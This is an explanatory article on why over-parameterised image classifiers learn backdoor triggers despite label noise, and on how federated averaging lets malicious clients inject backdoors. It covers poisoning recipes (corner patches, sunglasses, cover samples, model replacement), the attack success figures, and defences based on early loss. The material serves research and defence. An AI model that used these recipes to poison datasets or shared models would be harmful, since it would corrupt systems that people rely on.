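# Why over-parameterised models learn backdoor triggers despite label noise, and how federated learning adds sources of backdoors

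## What are backdoors, label noise, over-parameterised models and federated learning?

A backdoor is a behaviour that a machine-learning model learns in training and shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model works normally. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by adding altered examples to the training data, and very few can be enough. Large modern models are easy targets because they can fit almost any labels. Federated learning, in which many parties train one model together, gives attackers more ways to plant backdoors.

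CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs used to train image classifiers, has 50,000 training images, 5,000 for each of ten classes. An attacker could stamp a black-and-white patch of three by three pixels into a corner of 75 of these images and change their labels to "bird". A classifier trained on the collection would still label a photograph of a frog "frog", but would probably label the same photograph "bird" if it had the patch. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) ran this attack with different classes in place of "bird" and found that about 75 images were enough for it to work very well.

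The target label is the output the attacker wants for any input with the trigger, in this case "bird". Each of the 75 altered images is a poisoned example. The poison fraction is their share of the training set, here 0.15%. The denominator is worth checking, because in most of their experiments Turner and colleagues count within the target class, where the same 75 images make up 1.5%.

Two numbers describe how well such an attack works. Clean accuracy is the share of normal test images, without the patch, that the model labels correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test images from other classes that receive the target label once the attacker adds the trigger:

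$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\left[f(T(x)) = y^{*} \mid y \neq y^{*}\right]$$

Here $x$ is a test image, $y$ is its true label, $T$ is the operation that adds the trigger, $f$ is the trained model, and $y^{*}$ is the target label. The condition after the bar excludes images that really are birds. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) omits this condition, which changes the scale. On a test set with ten equal classes, a perfect classifier that ignores the patch scores 0% with the condition and 10% without it.

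The attacker wants both clean accuracy and attack success rate to be high. High clean accuracy makes a backdoor hard to notice, because an owner who tests the model on ordinary photographs measures only clean accuracy.

The attacker in this example changes both the image and the label, so anyone who looks at the result can see a frog labelled "bird". Turner and colleagues tested whether an attacker could change the image alone. Stamping the patch on real birds hardly works, because the network can already learn the label from the bird's own features. Even with a quarter of the target class poisoned, the attack passed 50% success for only one of the ten classes. So they distorted each bird slightly before stamping it, enough to make it hard for a network to classify but not for a person. With 75 such images, the attack passed 50% success on half of the classes, and accuracy on clean images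 did not visibly drop.

An attacker can also create a backdoor by changing only the labels of training images. The trigger is then something that already occurs in the images. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a model that classifies cars with a racing stripe as birds. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) covers how to audit training labels for label-only backdoors.

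### Wrong labels by accident and by design

Label noise means wrong labels in the training data, whatever their cause. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) cites reported rates between 8.0% and 38.5% for real-world datasets. A frog image that an attacker has relabelled "bird" is also label noise, so one training set can contain both ordinary errors and an attacker's wrong labels. Background label noise means only the ordinary errors, which have nothing to do with a trigger.

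Researchers sort label noise by what the chance of an error depends on. Write $y$ for the true label, $\tilde{y}$ for the label in the dataset and $c$ for the number of classes. Under uniform noise every label has the same probability $\delta$ of being wrong, and all wrong labels are equally likely:

$$P(\tilde{y} = j \mid y = i) = \frac{\delta}{c-1} \quad \text{for } j \neq i$$

Under class-dependent noise, the probability of each wrong label depends on the true class. For example, people mislabel dogs as cats more often than as fish. A table with one error rate for each pair of classes fully describes this noise. Under input-dependent noise, the probability $P(\tilde{y} \mid x, y)$ also depends on the individual example $x$, so such a table is not enough. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) illustrates this with a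 photograph of a dog that loses contrast until the fur and snout disappear, leaving a dark silhouette that could easily be mistaken for a black cat. People would not make this mistake with a sharp photograph of the same dog.

The type of noise can matter as much as the amount. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) trained a small network to classify pictures of clothing with 35% of the labels wrong. The network reached 89% accuracy on clean test images under both uniform and class-dependent noise, but only 76% under input-dependent noise, where the errors fell on images that resembled another class. With 75% of the labels wrong, accuracy was still 81% under uniform noise but 21% under class-dependent noise. Islam and colleagues report something similar for Co-Teaching and DivideMix, two training methods designed to cope with wrong labels. Both failed under some input-dependent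 noise in ways they did not under comparable levels of noise from fallible annotators.

A conventional backdoor, with image and label both changed, is an extreme case of input-dependent noise. Leaving background label noise aside, the labels in the poisoned training set follow this rule:

$$P(\tilde{y} = y^{*} \mid x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \text{ carries the trigger} \\ 0 & \text{if } x \text{ does not carry it and } y \neq y^{*} \end{cases}$$

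Suppose the 75 images come in roughly equal numbers from the nine classes other than "bird", which have 45,000 images between them. A table of error rates by class would show that about one image in 600 from each class has the label "bird", which looks like minor carelessness by annotators. Splitting the images by whether they have the patch would instead show an error rate of 100% in one group and zero in the other.

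Backdoors resemble ordinary label noise only in part. Ordinary input-dependent errors are concentrated on ambiguous images, whereas a patch has no connection with frogs or birds and the attacker can put it on any image. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) distinguishes backdoors from other malicious noise by the attacker's aim, which is to affect only the marked examples and leave the classifier unchanged on clean ones. An attack that changes only images involves no label noise, since every label is correct. Still, the two problems are similar enough that methods for noisy labels can help defend against backdoors. One stage of the defence in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) is a training method for noisy labels, and the defence still worked when other methods of that type replaced it.

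### Parameter count and spare capacity

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. An over-parameterised model has more of them than it needs to fit its training data, and deep networks commonly have far more. Song and colleagues cite a demonstration by Zhang and colleagues that such networks can fit an entire training set, however many of its labels are corrupt.

A model's ability to learn a backdoor depends on its spare capacity, which is its ability to fit extra patterns without changing its answers on normal data. Spare capacity depends on the data as well as the model, so the parameter count alone doesn't determine it. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) uses capacity in a broader sense, describing a network's high capacity in passing as its large number of parameters.

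In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner of handwritten digit images as a trigger, after checking that this pixel was dark in every normal image. The simplest possible classifier for these digits multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each digit. On normal images, the weights for the corner pixel always multiply zero, so an attacker could set them to any value without changing a clean answer. Yet a large enough weight in favour of "5" would make the classifier label every digit with a bright corner as a 5. If the corner pixel varied from one normal digit to the next, large changes to those weights would start to spoil clean answers, so the classifier would have less spare capacity with the same number of parameters.

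Gu and colleagues used a deep network, in which no weight is so obviously free. They pictured the ideal backdoor as two parallel networks, one to classify the digit and one to detect the trigger, with a final layer that lets the detector override the classifier. Their attacker could not add a second network, because the user had fixed the architecture. They therefore trained the one network on poisoned examples, and it learned both tasks. When the attack mapped one digit to another, the error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of the triggered digits did not get the attacker's label. Some of the first-layer filters they inspected in the backdoored networks appeared to respond only to the trigger.

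### One round of federated averaging

Federated learning trains one shared model on data that stays with its owners. The participants, called clients, may be phones or organisations such as hospitals. According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2019), a typical phone application might draw on a million to ten billion devices and use 50 to 5,000 of them at a time, while a federation of organisations usually has 2 to 100 members.

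McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, named the approach and introduced its standard algorithm, federated averaging. Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server holds the current model, with parameters $w_t$. It picks a random set $S_t$ of clients and sends them the model. Each sampled client $k$ trains the model on its own $n_k$ examples, often in several passes, and ends up with its own version of the parameters, $w_{t+1}^{k}$. It returns the update $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^{k} - w_t$, the change that its training made. The server then combines the updates, a step called aggregation, by taking a weighted average and adding it to the old model:

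$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n_{S_t}} \, \Delta_k \qquad \text{where} \qquad n_{S_t} = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k$$

The new parameters $w_{t+1}$ are the starting point of the next round. The fraction is the client's weight: its number of examples divided by the number that all sampled clients hold together. McMahan and colleagues average the clients' full parameters instead of their updates, which gives the same result because the weights add up to one. (Their printed formula runs over all clients, sampled or not. When only some clients train, the server has to scale the weights to the sample, as above.)

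Suppose three clients take part, with 100, 300 and 600 examples, so their updates have weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If the first client's update contains a change that would install a backdoor, and the other updates neither promote nor oppose it, a tenth of that change reaches the shared model. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in FL* (2023) describes this dilution by honest clients as a source of resilience in federated learning.

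However, a malicious client can do more than someone who only tampers with a dataset. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) points out that the client has complete control over its own data and labels and over the update it sends. It can therefore poison its data and train honestly on the result (data poisoning), or tamper with the training or the update itself (model poisoning). The best-known form of model poisoning is model replacement, in which the client enlarges its update so that its effect remains after averaging. As Bagdasaryan and colleagues note, the attacker controls only the few clients it has compromised and cannot change the server's aggregation or the training that honest clients do.

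Newer attacks follow the same steps but change the inputs. In *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026), malicious clients use an image-editing model to add realistic black sunglasses to people in their photographs. They then train on the original and edited photographs and return the result to the server, as other clients do.

### Where the attacks came from

BadNets, which Gu and colleagues published in August 2017, assumes an attacker who can interfere with training at will, either as a contractor who trains a network for a customer or as someone who offers a ready-made network for download. Besides the digits, the researchers attacked a detector of US traffic signs, using a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The backdoored detectors classified more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. The researchers then photographed a stop sign near their office with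 a real yellow Post-it on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

In December of that year, Chen and colleagues showed that a much weaker attacker could succeed without knowing the model or the training data, just by adding examples. They used about 600,000 face images of 1,283 people. Adding 57 images of faces with purple sunglasses edited in, all labelled as the target person, gave an attack success rate above 90%. These were only about one in ten thousand of all the images, but they would make up more than a tenth of the target's images if the target started with the average number, which was fewer than 500.

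Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced backdoor attacks on federated learning in July 2018, and Bhagoji and colleagues published a variant several months later.

This history leaves two questions open. The first is why an over-parameterised model learns a trigger from a few dozen wrong labels when thousands of other wrong labels may hardly affect its answers. The second is where a backdoor can enter when many clients train one model, and how much each additional attacker matters.

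## Why does training average out random label errors but learn a trigger?

Random label errors mostly cancel out in training because they push the model in different directions. If annotators mislabel frogs at random, one frog may be labelled a ship, another a dog and another a truck. Poisoned examples all carry the same trigger and nearly all have the same label, so their effects add up, and a few hundred of them can outweigh ten thousand ordinary errors.

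A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, which is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label in the dataset. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training takes small steps the opposite way. For one image with label $\tilde{y}$, such a step pushes the score of class $k$ by an amount proportional to

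$$\mathbb{1}[\tilde{y} = k] - p_k$$

The first term is 1 if the image has label $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $p_k$ is the probability the model currently gives class $k$. At the start of training on ten classes, every $p_k$ is about 0.1. A frog image labelled "frog" therefore pushes the frog score up by 0.9 and every other score down by 0.1. If the same image is labelled "ship", it pushes the ship score up by 0.9 and the others, including the frog score, down by 0.1.

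Now suppose an attacker stamps a patch on 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, 50 from each class, and labels them all "bird". Careless annotators then change 20% of all labels, each to one of the other nine classes at random. On average, the labels come out like this:

| Group | Images | Most common label | Each other label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each class, without the patch | 4,950 | 3,960 (the true class) | 110 |
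| All images with the patch | 500 | 400 ("bird") | about 11 |

Of the 4,950 frogs without the patch, 990 have wrong labels. Each wrong label pushes the score for that class up by 0.9. But for every frog labelled "ship", eight have other wrong labels, and each of those pushes the ship score down by 0.1. Averaged over all 990, the push towards each wrong class is only 0.011. Each error also pushes the frog score down by 0.1, but the 3,960 correct labels easily outweigh this. Over the whole group, the average push towards "frog" is 0.7, compared with 0.9 without errors, so the noise makes the push about a fifth weaker but doesn't change its direction.

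The sums for the 500 patched images are the same, with "bird" in place of "frog". They push the bird score up by 0.7 on average, and "bird" outnumbers each other label 36 to 1, as the true label does in each clean class. The 9,900 errors among the clean images fall into 90 combinations of true class and wrong label, with 110 errors in each. For each combination, the correct labels in the true class outnumber the errors 36 to 1.

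A patched frog still looks like a frog, yet the trained model labels it "bird". In the simplest classifier, a training step changes a pixel's weight by the push on the score times the pixel's brightness. The features frogs share appear in 3,960 images labelled "frog" and in only 40 patched frogs labelled "bird", so they still count towards "frog". The patch's pixels, however, are the same in all 500 patched images. If those pixels have zero brightness in clean images, like the corner pixel in Gu and colleagues' digits, no clean image changes their weights.

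Patched frogs keep pushing the model towards "bird" for as long as it gets them wrong. Once the model gives "frog" a probability of 80% and every other class 2.2%, its predictions match how often each label appears on clean frogs, so their average push is zero. Patched frogs still push the bird score up by about 0.78. Training therefore keeps increasing the patch's weights until the patch outweighs the frog's features. To reduce the loss on clean frogs any further, the model would have to memorise individual mislabelled images, which large networks can also do.

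Networks train on small batches, so the effects of the patched images add up mostly over many steps. With 128 images in a batch, one pass through CIFAR-10 takes about 390 steps, and each batch contains on average between one and two of the 500 patched images. With the 75 images that Turner and colleagues used, only about one batch in six would contain any. The updates from patched images still accumulate because they all change the patch's weights in the same direction.

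### How much random noise networks tolerate

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, tested how much label noise the cancellation can withstand. Earlier experiments had replaced correct labels with wrong ones, which reduces both the number and the share of correct labels. Rolnick and colleagues kept every correctly labelled image and added $\alpha$ randomly labelled images for each. The 20% noise in the worked example is mild by this measure, equivalent to an $\alpha$ of about 0.29.

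The experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, went up to $\alpha = 100$, or 100 random labels for each correct one. At that level, 11 of every 101 labels are correct, compared with 10.1 if all of them were random. A four-layer convolutional network, the standard type for images, still classified 91% of clean test digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, with ten random labels for each correct one, a 101-layer network reached 85%. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, with five random labels for each correct one, an 18-layer network included the true class in its top five predictions 70% of the time.

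These results depend on having a large enough absolute number of correct labels. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels at $\alpha = 10$ and about 10,000 at $\alpha = 50$. This makes sense if errors cancel only on average, since it takes more examples to distinguish a weak signal from random variation.

Two further experiments support cancellation more directly. If errors cancel within a batch, larger batches should tolerate more noise, and they did. Rolnick and colleagues then simulated an infinitely large batch by replacing the noisy labels with a loss function equal to their average effect. With this loss, accuracy did not fall at all as $\alpha$ rose. They conclude that noise reduces the effective batch size, but offer cancellation only as "one possible explanation". Both experiments used a two-layer convolutional network on MNIST.

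Rolnick and colleagues tested unevenly spread errors by making one wrong label steadily more common within each class, with 20 noisy labels for each correct one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until that wrong label was almost as common as the correct one. It made little difference whether the wrong label was a digit that networks easily confuse with the true one. So a network can tolerate many wrong labels as long as the correct one is still the most common in its group. Among patched images, the most common label is the attacker's, so the same tolerance helps the network learn the trigger.

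They also added images of pure static with random labels to CIFAR-10, and accuracy did not drop at any noise level. Mislabelled images from a different photograph collection lowered accuracy about half as much as mislabelled CIFAR-10 images did. Wrong labels apparently do little harm to accuracy on normal inputs when the mislabelled inputs look nothing like them. This may be part of the reason a backdoor reduces clean accuracy so little, although a frog image with a trigger patch resembles a normal image far more than static does.

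Rolnick and colleagues explicitly assume that label errors come from a random process, not an adversary. In their experiments, the wrong label could depend on the true class but never on the image itself, whereas in a backdoor attack it does depend on the image.

### The threshold and its assumptions

There is a proof for uniform noise. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, consider $c$ classes and a probability $\delta$ that a label is wrong. They show that a suitable network trained on the noisy labels approaches the lowest error any classifier could achieve, provided that

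$$\delta < \frac{c-1}{c}$$

For ten classes the limit is 90%. The proof compares two probabilities for an input $x$: the chance $\pi_k(x)$ that its true label is $k$, and the chance $\tilde{\pi}_k(x)$ that its label in the noisy dataset is $k$. They are related by

$$\tilde{\pi}_k(x) = \lambda \, \pi_k(x) + \frac{1-\lambda}{c} \qquad \text{where} \qquad \lambda = 1 - \frac{c\,\delta}{c-1}$$

Noise shrinks the differences between class probabilities by the factor $\lambda$ and spreads the remaining probability equally across all classes. The most likely class therefore stays the most likely as long as $\lambda$ is positive. In the worked example, $\lambda$ is 0.78, the same factor by which the average push shrank from 0.9 to 0.7. At $\delta = 0.9$, $\lambda$ reaches zero and the labels carry no information.

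A "suitable" network here is one whose estimated probabilities converge to the true ones as the amount of data grows without limit, so the theorem gives no definite result for a particular network trained on 50,000 images. Mathematicians have proved this convergence for some networks with fewer parameters than training examples and, given the right starting values, step size and number of steps, for some with more. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that did not enforce the convergence condition, Priebe and colleagues found that accuracy fell very slowly until the noise was close to the threshold.

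The theorem does not require the original labels to be correct, so it also applies to a dataset containing a backdoor. Suppose $\pi_k(x)$ describes the poisoned dataset before the annotators' errors, with patched images labelled "birds". A suitable network trained on the noisy version will still classify patched images as birds for any $\delta$ below 90%, provided that the background label noise is uniform on patched images too and the poison fraction stays fixed as the dataset grows. Later experiments test how well real attacks work under background label noise.

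Random label errors average out less well when annotators mislabel one class more often than another. Priebe and colleagues cite an older formula for two classes, in which the ratio of the final error to the minimum error grows with the difference between the mislabelling rates. If annotators mislabel 10% of one class and 30% of the other, the formula gives a final error of twice the minimum.

Which images are mislabelled also matters. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) derives the same 90% tipping point for uniform noise with ten classes. If all errors in a class go to a single wrong label, the tipping point falls to 50%, however many classes there are. If errors depend on the individual input, there may be no safe level of noise. In the worst case, the inputs whose true class is most obvious each get the next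 most likely label. With ten classes of artificial points in a plane, such errors significantly reduced a small network's accuracy when only 10% or 20% of labels were wrong.

The contrast was weaker on real images. Oyen and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with four methods designed for noisy labels. With 20% of labels wrong, accuracy was between 86% and 91% whether the errors depended on the class alone or on the image. However, the image-dependent errors followed visual similarity and were not the worst case from the theory.

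The attacker in the worked example also concentrates the errors, mislabelling 450 of the 500 patched images (the other 50 already showed birds). These errors make up 0.9% of the dataset and would be harmless if spread at random. But they make up 90% of the patched images, well above the tipping point, which is 50% because every error goes to the same label.

### How quickly networks learn triggers

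If poisoned examples all push a network's weights in the same direction, the network should learn them quickly. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the average training loss on clean and poisoned examples separately. For all nine attacks, the loss fell much faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones in the first few epochs (passes through the training data). For six of them, the loss on poisoned examples was almost zero after two epochs. It fell more slowly for the other three: one that overlays a faint wave pattern on the whole image, and two that work on the network's internal features instead of adding a fixed visible pattern. Li and colleagues also tested the BadNets patch attack with between 1% and 10% of examples poisoned, and the loss on poisoned examples fell faster the more they poisoned.

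Li and colleagues built a defence on this head start, but picking out the examples with the lowest loss did not work well. After 20 epochs of training with the BadNets patch, only 26% of the lowest-loss images were poisoned, compared with the 10% expected by chance, because the network had by then learned many clean images too. They therefore changed the training so that whenever an example's loss fell below 0.5, the next step raised it again. All the images they then picked out were poisoned, and training the network to unlearn those images reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 3%.

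One of their side experiments tests the role of the shared label. They shuffled the labels within the most suspicious 20% of the training set and trained on the result. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 30%. When they shuffled only the most suspicious 1%, it stayed at almost 100%, presumably because about nine in ten poisoned examples kept the target label. This is what the counting argument predicts. But replacing the labels of the suspicious 20% with random ones, which should break the link between trigger and label at least as well, only reduced the success rate to 75%, so the experiment supports the argument only partly.

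Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, measured the gradients themselves, again on CIFAR-10. For each parameter they computed a signal-to-noise ratio over a set of training examples:

$$\text{GSNR} = \frac{(\text{mean of the gradient})^2}{\text{variance of the gradient}}$$

The ratio is high when most examples would change the parameter in the same direction. Wu and colleagues used an attack that blends a faint second image into the whole picture. The average ratio was much higher for poisoned examples than for clean ones at every poison fraction and trigger strength they tried, especially early in training. Poisoned examples also had much larger gradients.

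Their explanation is that the poisoned examples all have one label while the clean ones have ten. This is surely part of the reason, but the comparison can't separate the effects of a shared label and a shared trigger. In the worked example, the push on the bird score at the start of training has a ratio of about 3 across the patched images. The ratio is also about 3 across clean birds alone, but it is zero across clean images of all ten classes because the pushes cancel. A fairer comparison would have used a single clean class, to show how much the shared trigger adds.

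They also counted how often the network forgot an example, meaning that it predicted the example's label correctly after one epoch but not after the next. The network forgot poisoned examples less often as the poison fraction and trigger strength increased. Once both were high enough, it forgot poisoned examples less often than clean ones.

In BackdoorBench's loss curves, the loss on poisoned examples fell faster than on clean ones in most cases, but for the BadNets patch it fell more slowly, even though the attack ended with a high success rate. Wu and colleagues suspect the cause is data augmentation, the routine practice of randomly altering images during training, which may damage a small patch. Li and colleagues had switched augmentation off for their attacks because it weakens backdoors, and in their experiments the patch was among the triggers learned fastest. This makes the explanation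 plausible, but it is not established because the two studies also used different networks.

*Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) tests the role of the shared label more directly by varying the number of target labels among the poisoned examples. The loss on these examples dropped rapidly only when there was a single target label, and the effect weakened as the number grew. With ten target labels, the loss was higher on poisoned examples than on clean ones. If patched images have ten labels in equal numbers, the labels' effects on the patch cancel out, and the patch alone no longer favours any class. The network has to recognise both the object and the patch to get the label right.

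### Weak triggers

Early learning seems to explain why strong backdoors succeed, but not why weak ones do. Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, call a backdoor weak if the trigger is small, the poison fraction is low, or the attacker adds cover samples, which are images that carry the trigger but keep their true labels. When they plotted the losses for an attack with cover samples, the network had learned the clean examples before the poisoned ones.

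Cover samples, which are patched images that keep their true labels, work against the trigger. If half of the 500 patched images are cover samples and there is no background label noise, "bird" has 275 of the 500 labels: 250 from the relabelled images and 25 from cover samples that show birds. Each other class has 25. The average push towards "bird" drops from 0.9 to 0.45. "Bird" is still by far the most common label, so the network should still learn the trigger, but more slowly.

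Guo and colleagues tested Li and colleagues' defence against three attacks on CIFAR-10. This version flagged the 5% of training images with the lowest loss after ten epochs. The last column of the table gives the share of poisoned images it flagged.

| Attack | Poison fraction | Attack success rate | Poisoned examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner pattern | 5% | 100% | 95% |
| Corner pattern | 0.3% | 99% | 2% |
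| Blended image with cover samples | 5% | 82% | 0% |
| Blended image with cover samples | 0.3% | 51% | 0% |
| Faint high-frequency pattern, labels unchanged | 5% | 99% | 93% |
| Faint high-frequency pattern, labels unchanged | 0.3% | 70% | 1% |

When 0.3% of the images were poisoned with the corner pattern, only 150 in total, the attack still worked 99% of the time. Yet the defence flagged 2% of the poisoned images, fewer than the 5% that a random choice would have caught. The network did learn these examples, but not early in training. On ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, the defence caught 43% of the same attack's examples, so how early a network learns a weak trigger also depends on the data.

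Wu and colleagues found the same fragility with Turner and colleagues' label-consistent attack. All 500 images that the defence isolated were poisoned when 10% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned, but none of the isolated images were when the rate was 5%.

The same account can explain strong and weak triggers if agreement and quantity have separate effects. Agreement among the poisoned examples, which does not depend on their number, determines whether the network has a consistent pattern to learn. The speed of learning depends on the total push. Without background label noise, 2,500 patched images push the bird score up by a total of 2,250 units at the start of training and 150 images push it up by 135, while a clean class of 5,000 pushes its own score up by 4,500. Wu and colleagues give a similar explanation for their lowest poison fraction, 0.1%. The gradients of the poisoned examples still agreed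 and were large, but there were too few examples to dominate the updates. As the network learns the clean images, their gradients shrink, and the poisoned examples it still gets wrong contribute a larger share of the remaining gradient.

It would be natural to conclude that an attacker should make the trigger as easy to learn as possible. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, show that this is wrong. They varied the strength $a$ of the trigger in the training data while keeping it fixed at test time, since in practice an attacker may not be able to use a larger sticker on a real stop sign. For a linear classifier trained with squared error, they proved that the influence of the trigger on the finished model is approximately

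$$h(a) = \frac{A\,a}{B + C a^2}$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are positive and depend on the data and the poison fraction. The influence rises at first, peaks at $a = \sqrt{B/C}$ and then declines. The reason is simple enough: a patch that is twice as bright needs only half the weight to produce the same score. Training stops increasing the weight once the poisoned examples fit, and the ordinary patch at test time then has too little effect. The peak moves towards stronger triggers as the poison fraction falls.

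Flynn and colleagues found the same rise and fall in an 18-layer network that learned to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart. They also found that a trigger works best along the direction in which normal data vary least. The dark corner pixel in BadNets fits this finding, since it did not vary at all in the normal data.

### Does the model have to be large?

The arithmetic does not depend on the number of parameters. A classifier with one weight per pixel and class, about as small as image classifiers get, can learn the corner-pixel trigger. Flynn and colleagues calculated the same rise and fall for linear models with fewer parameters than training examples and for those with more. The theorem of Priebe and colleagues also covers both cases.

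In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) attached a two-layer branch to a 16-layer network, averaged the two outputs and trained the whole model on poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. Under all five attacks they tried, the branch had a higher attack success rate than the deeper network early in training, and lower clean accuracy. After one epoch, most of the poisoned examples already formed a tight cluster in the branch's internal features. Since two layers can learn these triggers first, learning them does not require a huge model. The defence uses extra loss terms to encourage the branch to learn the trigger, then discards the branch after training. The deeper network could have learned the triggers too, and Zhu and colleagues warn that it may learn a complex one that the branch is slow to pick up.

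Model size may matter more for tolerating random label errors than for learning a trigger. Rolnick and colleagues found that, with 100 random labels for each correct one, a single-layer network classified about 40% of MNIST digits correctly, compared with 91% for the convolutional network. But the networks differ in both design and size, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two helped.

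This explains why a trigger is easy to learn, but it does not show that size makes a model vulnerable. However, the arithmetic assumes that the model has spare capacity for the patch. If the patch's pixels vary in normal images, the 49,500 clean images update the same weights as the 500 patched ones. The model then needs another way to distinguish the patch, and extra parameters might provide it.

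## Why does spare capacity make room for a backdoor?

A model without spare capacity can learn a trigger only by getting some normal inputs wrong. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) proves that, under its assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor if and only if the model has spare capacity that a permitted trigger can use.

### Fitting random labels

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, gives the best-known evidence of how much networks can fit. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one, so that the images gave no clue to their labels, and trained standard networks without changing the settings. A network with 1.6 million parameters fitted all 50,000 random labels. It classified 9.8% of test images correctly, about the same as guessing, compared with 86% after training on the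 true labels. A plain network with one hidden layer fitted 99.3% of the random labels. On ImageNet, with over a million images and 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95%.

Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on true ones. The networks also fitted the training set when random noise replaced the photographs, and they began to fit it sooner than they did real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the noise images differ more from each other than photographs of the same class do. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, most of the networks still fitted random labels, but AlexNet did not.

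Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ parameters can produce any labelling of $n$ different inputs, where $d$ is the number of values in each input. The network uses $d$ weights to reduce each image to a single number. It has one unit per image, and each unit switches on only when that number exceeds the unit's threshold. If the images are sorted by this number, each threshold can be set so that the unit switches on for its own image and later ones, but not for earlier ones. One can then choose the output weights in the same order, giving each image its label without changing the outputs for earlier images. This takes $n$ thresholds and $n$ output weights. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images of 3,072 values each, the total is 103,072 parameters, a sixteenth of the number in the 1.6-million-parameter network.

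These results show that networks have a lot of capacity, but not that any of it is spare, because a network trained on random labels gets normal images wrong. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. So the networks learned from the remaining correct labels and memorised the random ones, but became less accurate. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that the set of functions these networks can learn is not simple, even in practice, so a simple set of functions cannot be the reason they do well on natural data.

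### Where networks store wrong labels, and when this does harm

Benign overfitting is when a model fits its training data perfectly, including the wrong labels, and still does well on new inputs. One explanation is that the model uses a simple part of the input to fit most of the data and a complex part to memorise the exceptions, and the two do not interfere. A backdoor needs the same kind of separation so that the model can learn the trigger and still do well on clean inputs.

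In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) trained networks on entirely random CIFAR-10 labels, using data augmentation, which shows the network a freshly altered version of each image every time. To test what the network had learned about the images themselves, they compared features from before its last few layers, and classified each test image by the true labels of the training images with the most similar features. This was correct 76% of the time, compared with 12% after training without augmentation and 41% before any training. Only the last layers had fitted the random labels. Anagnostidis and colleagues argue that the network lacked the capacity to memorise every altered version separately, so it had to learn what the versions of an image have in common.

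A network can learn about its inputs even without useful labels. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) shows that the network's weights line up with the main directions in which the images vary, and that this alignment can help later training on real labels.

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, used a more ordinary mixture, with 10% of labels wrong, and did not find the wrong labels stored in the last layers. They reset one layer at a time and retrained it on only the correctly labelled images, keeping the other layers fixed. For most layers, the network still gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, even though the layer had been retrained without them. The memory of a single image often depended on only about five neurons or channels, scattered across the network. The two studies used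 different amounts of noise and different training methods, so their results do not necessarily conflict.

Maini and colleagues also showed that the two kinds of learning can be deliberately separated. They trained a network in which a small set of neurons was active only for particular examples. Switching these neurons off reduced accuracy on the mislabelled CIFAR-10 images from 99% to 3%, with little effect on the correctly labelled ones. In ordinary training, however, the two kinds of learning interfered strongly. The mislabelled 10% of images contributed as much to the gradients as the other 90%, and the gradients from the two groups pointed in nearly opposite directions in each layer.

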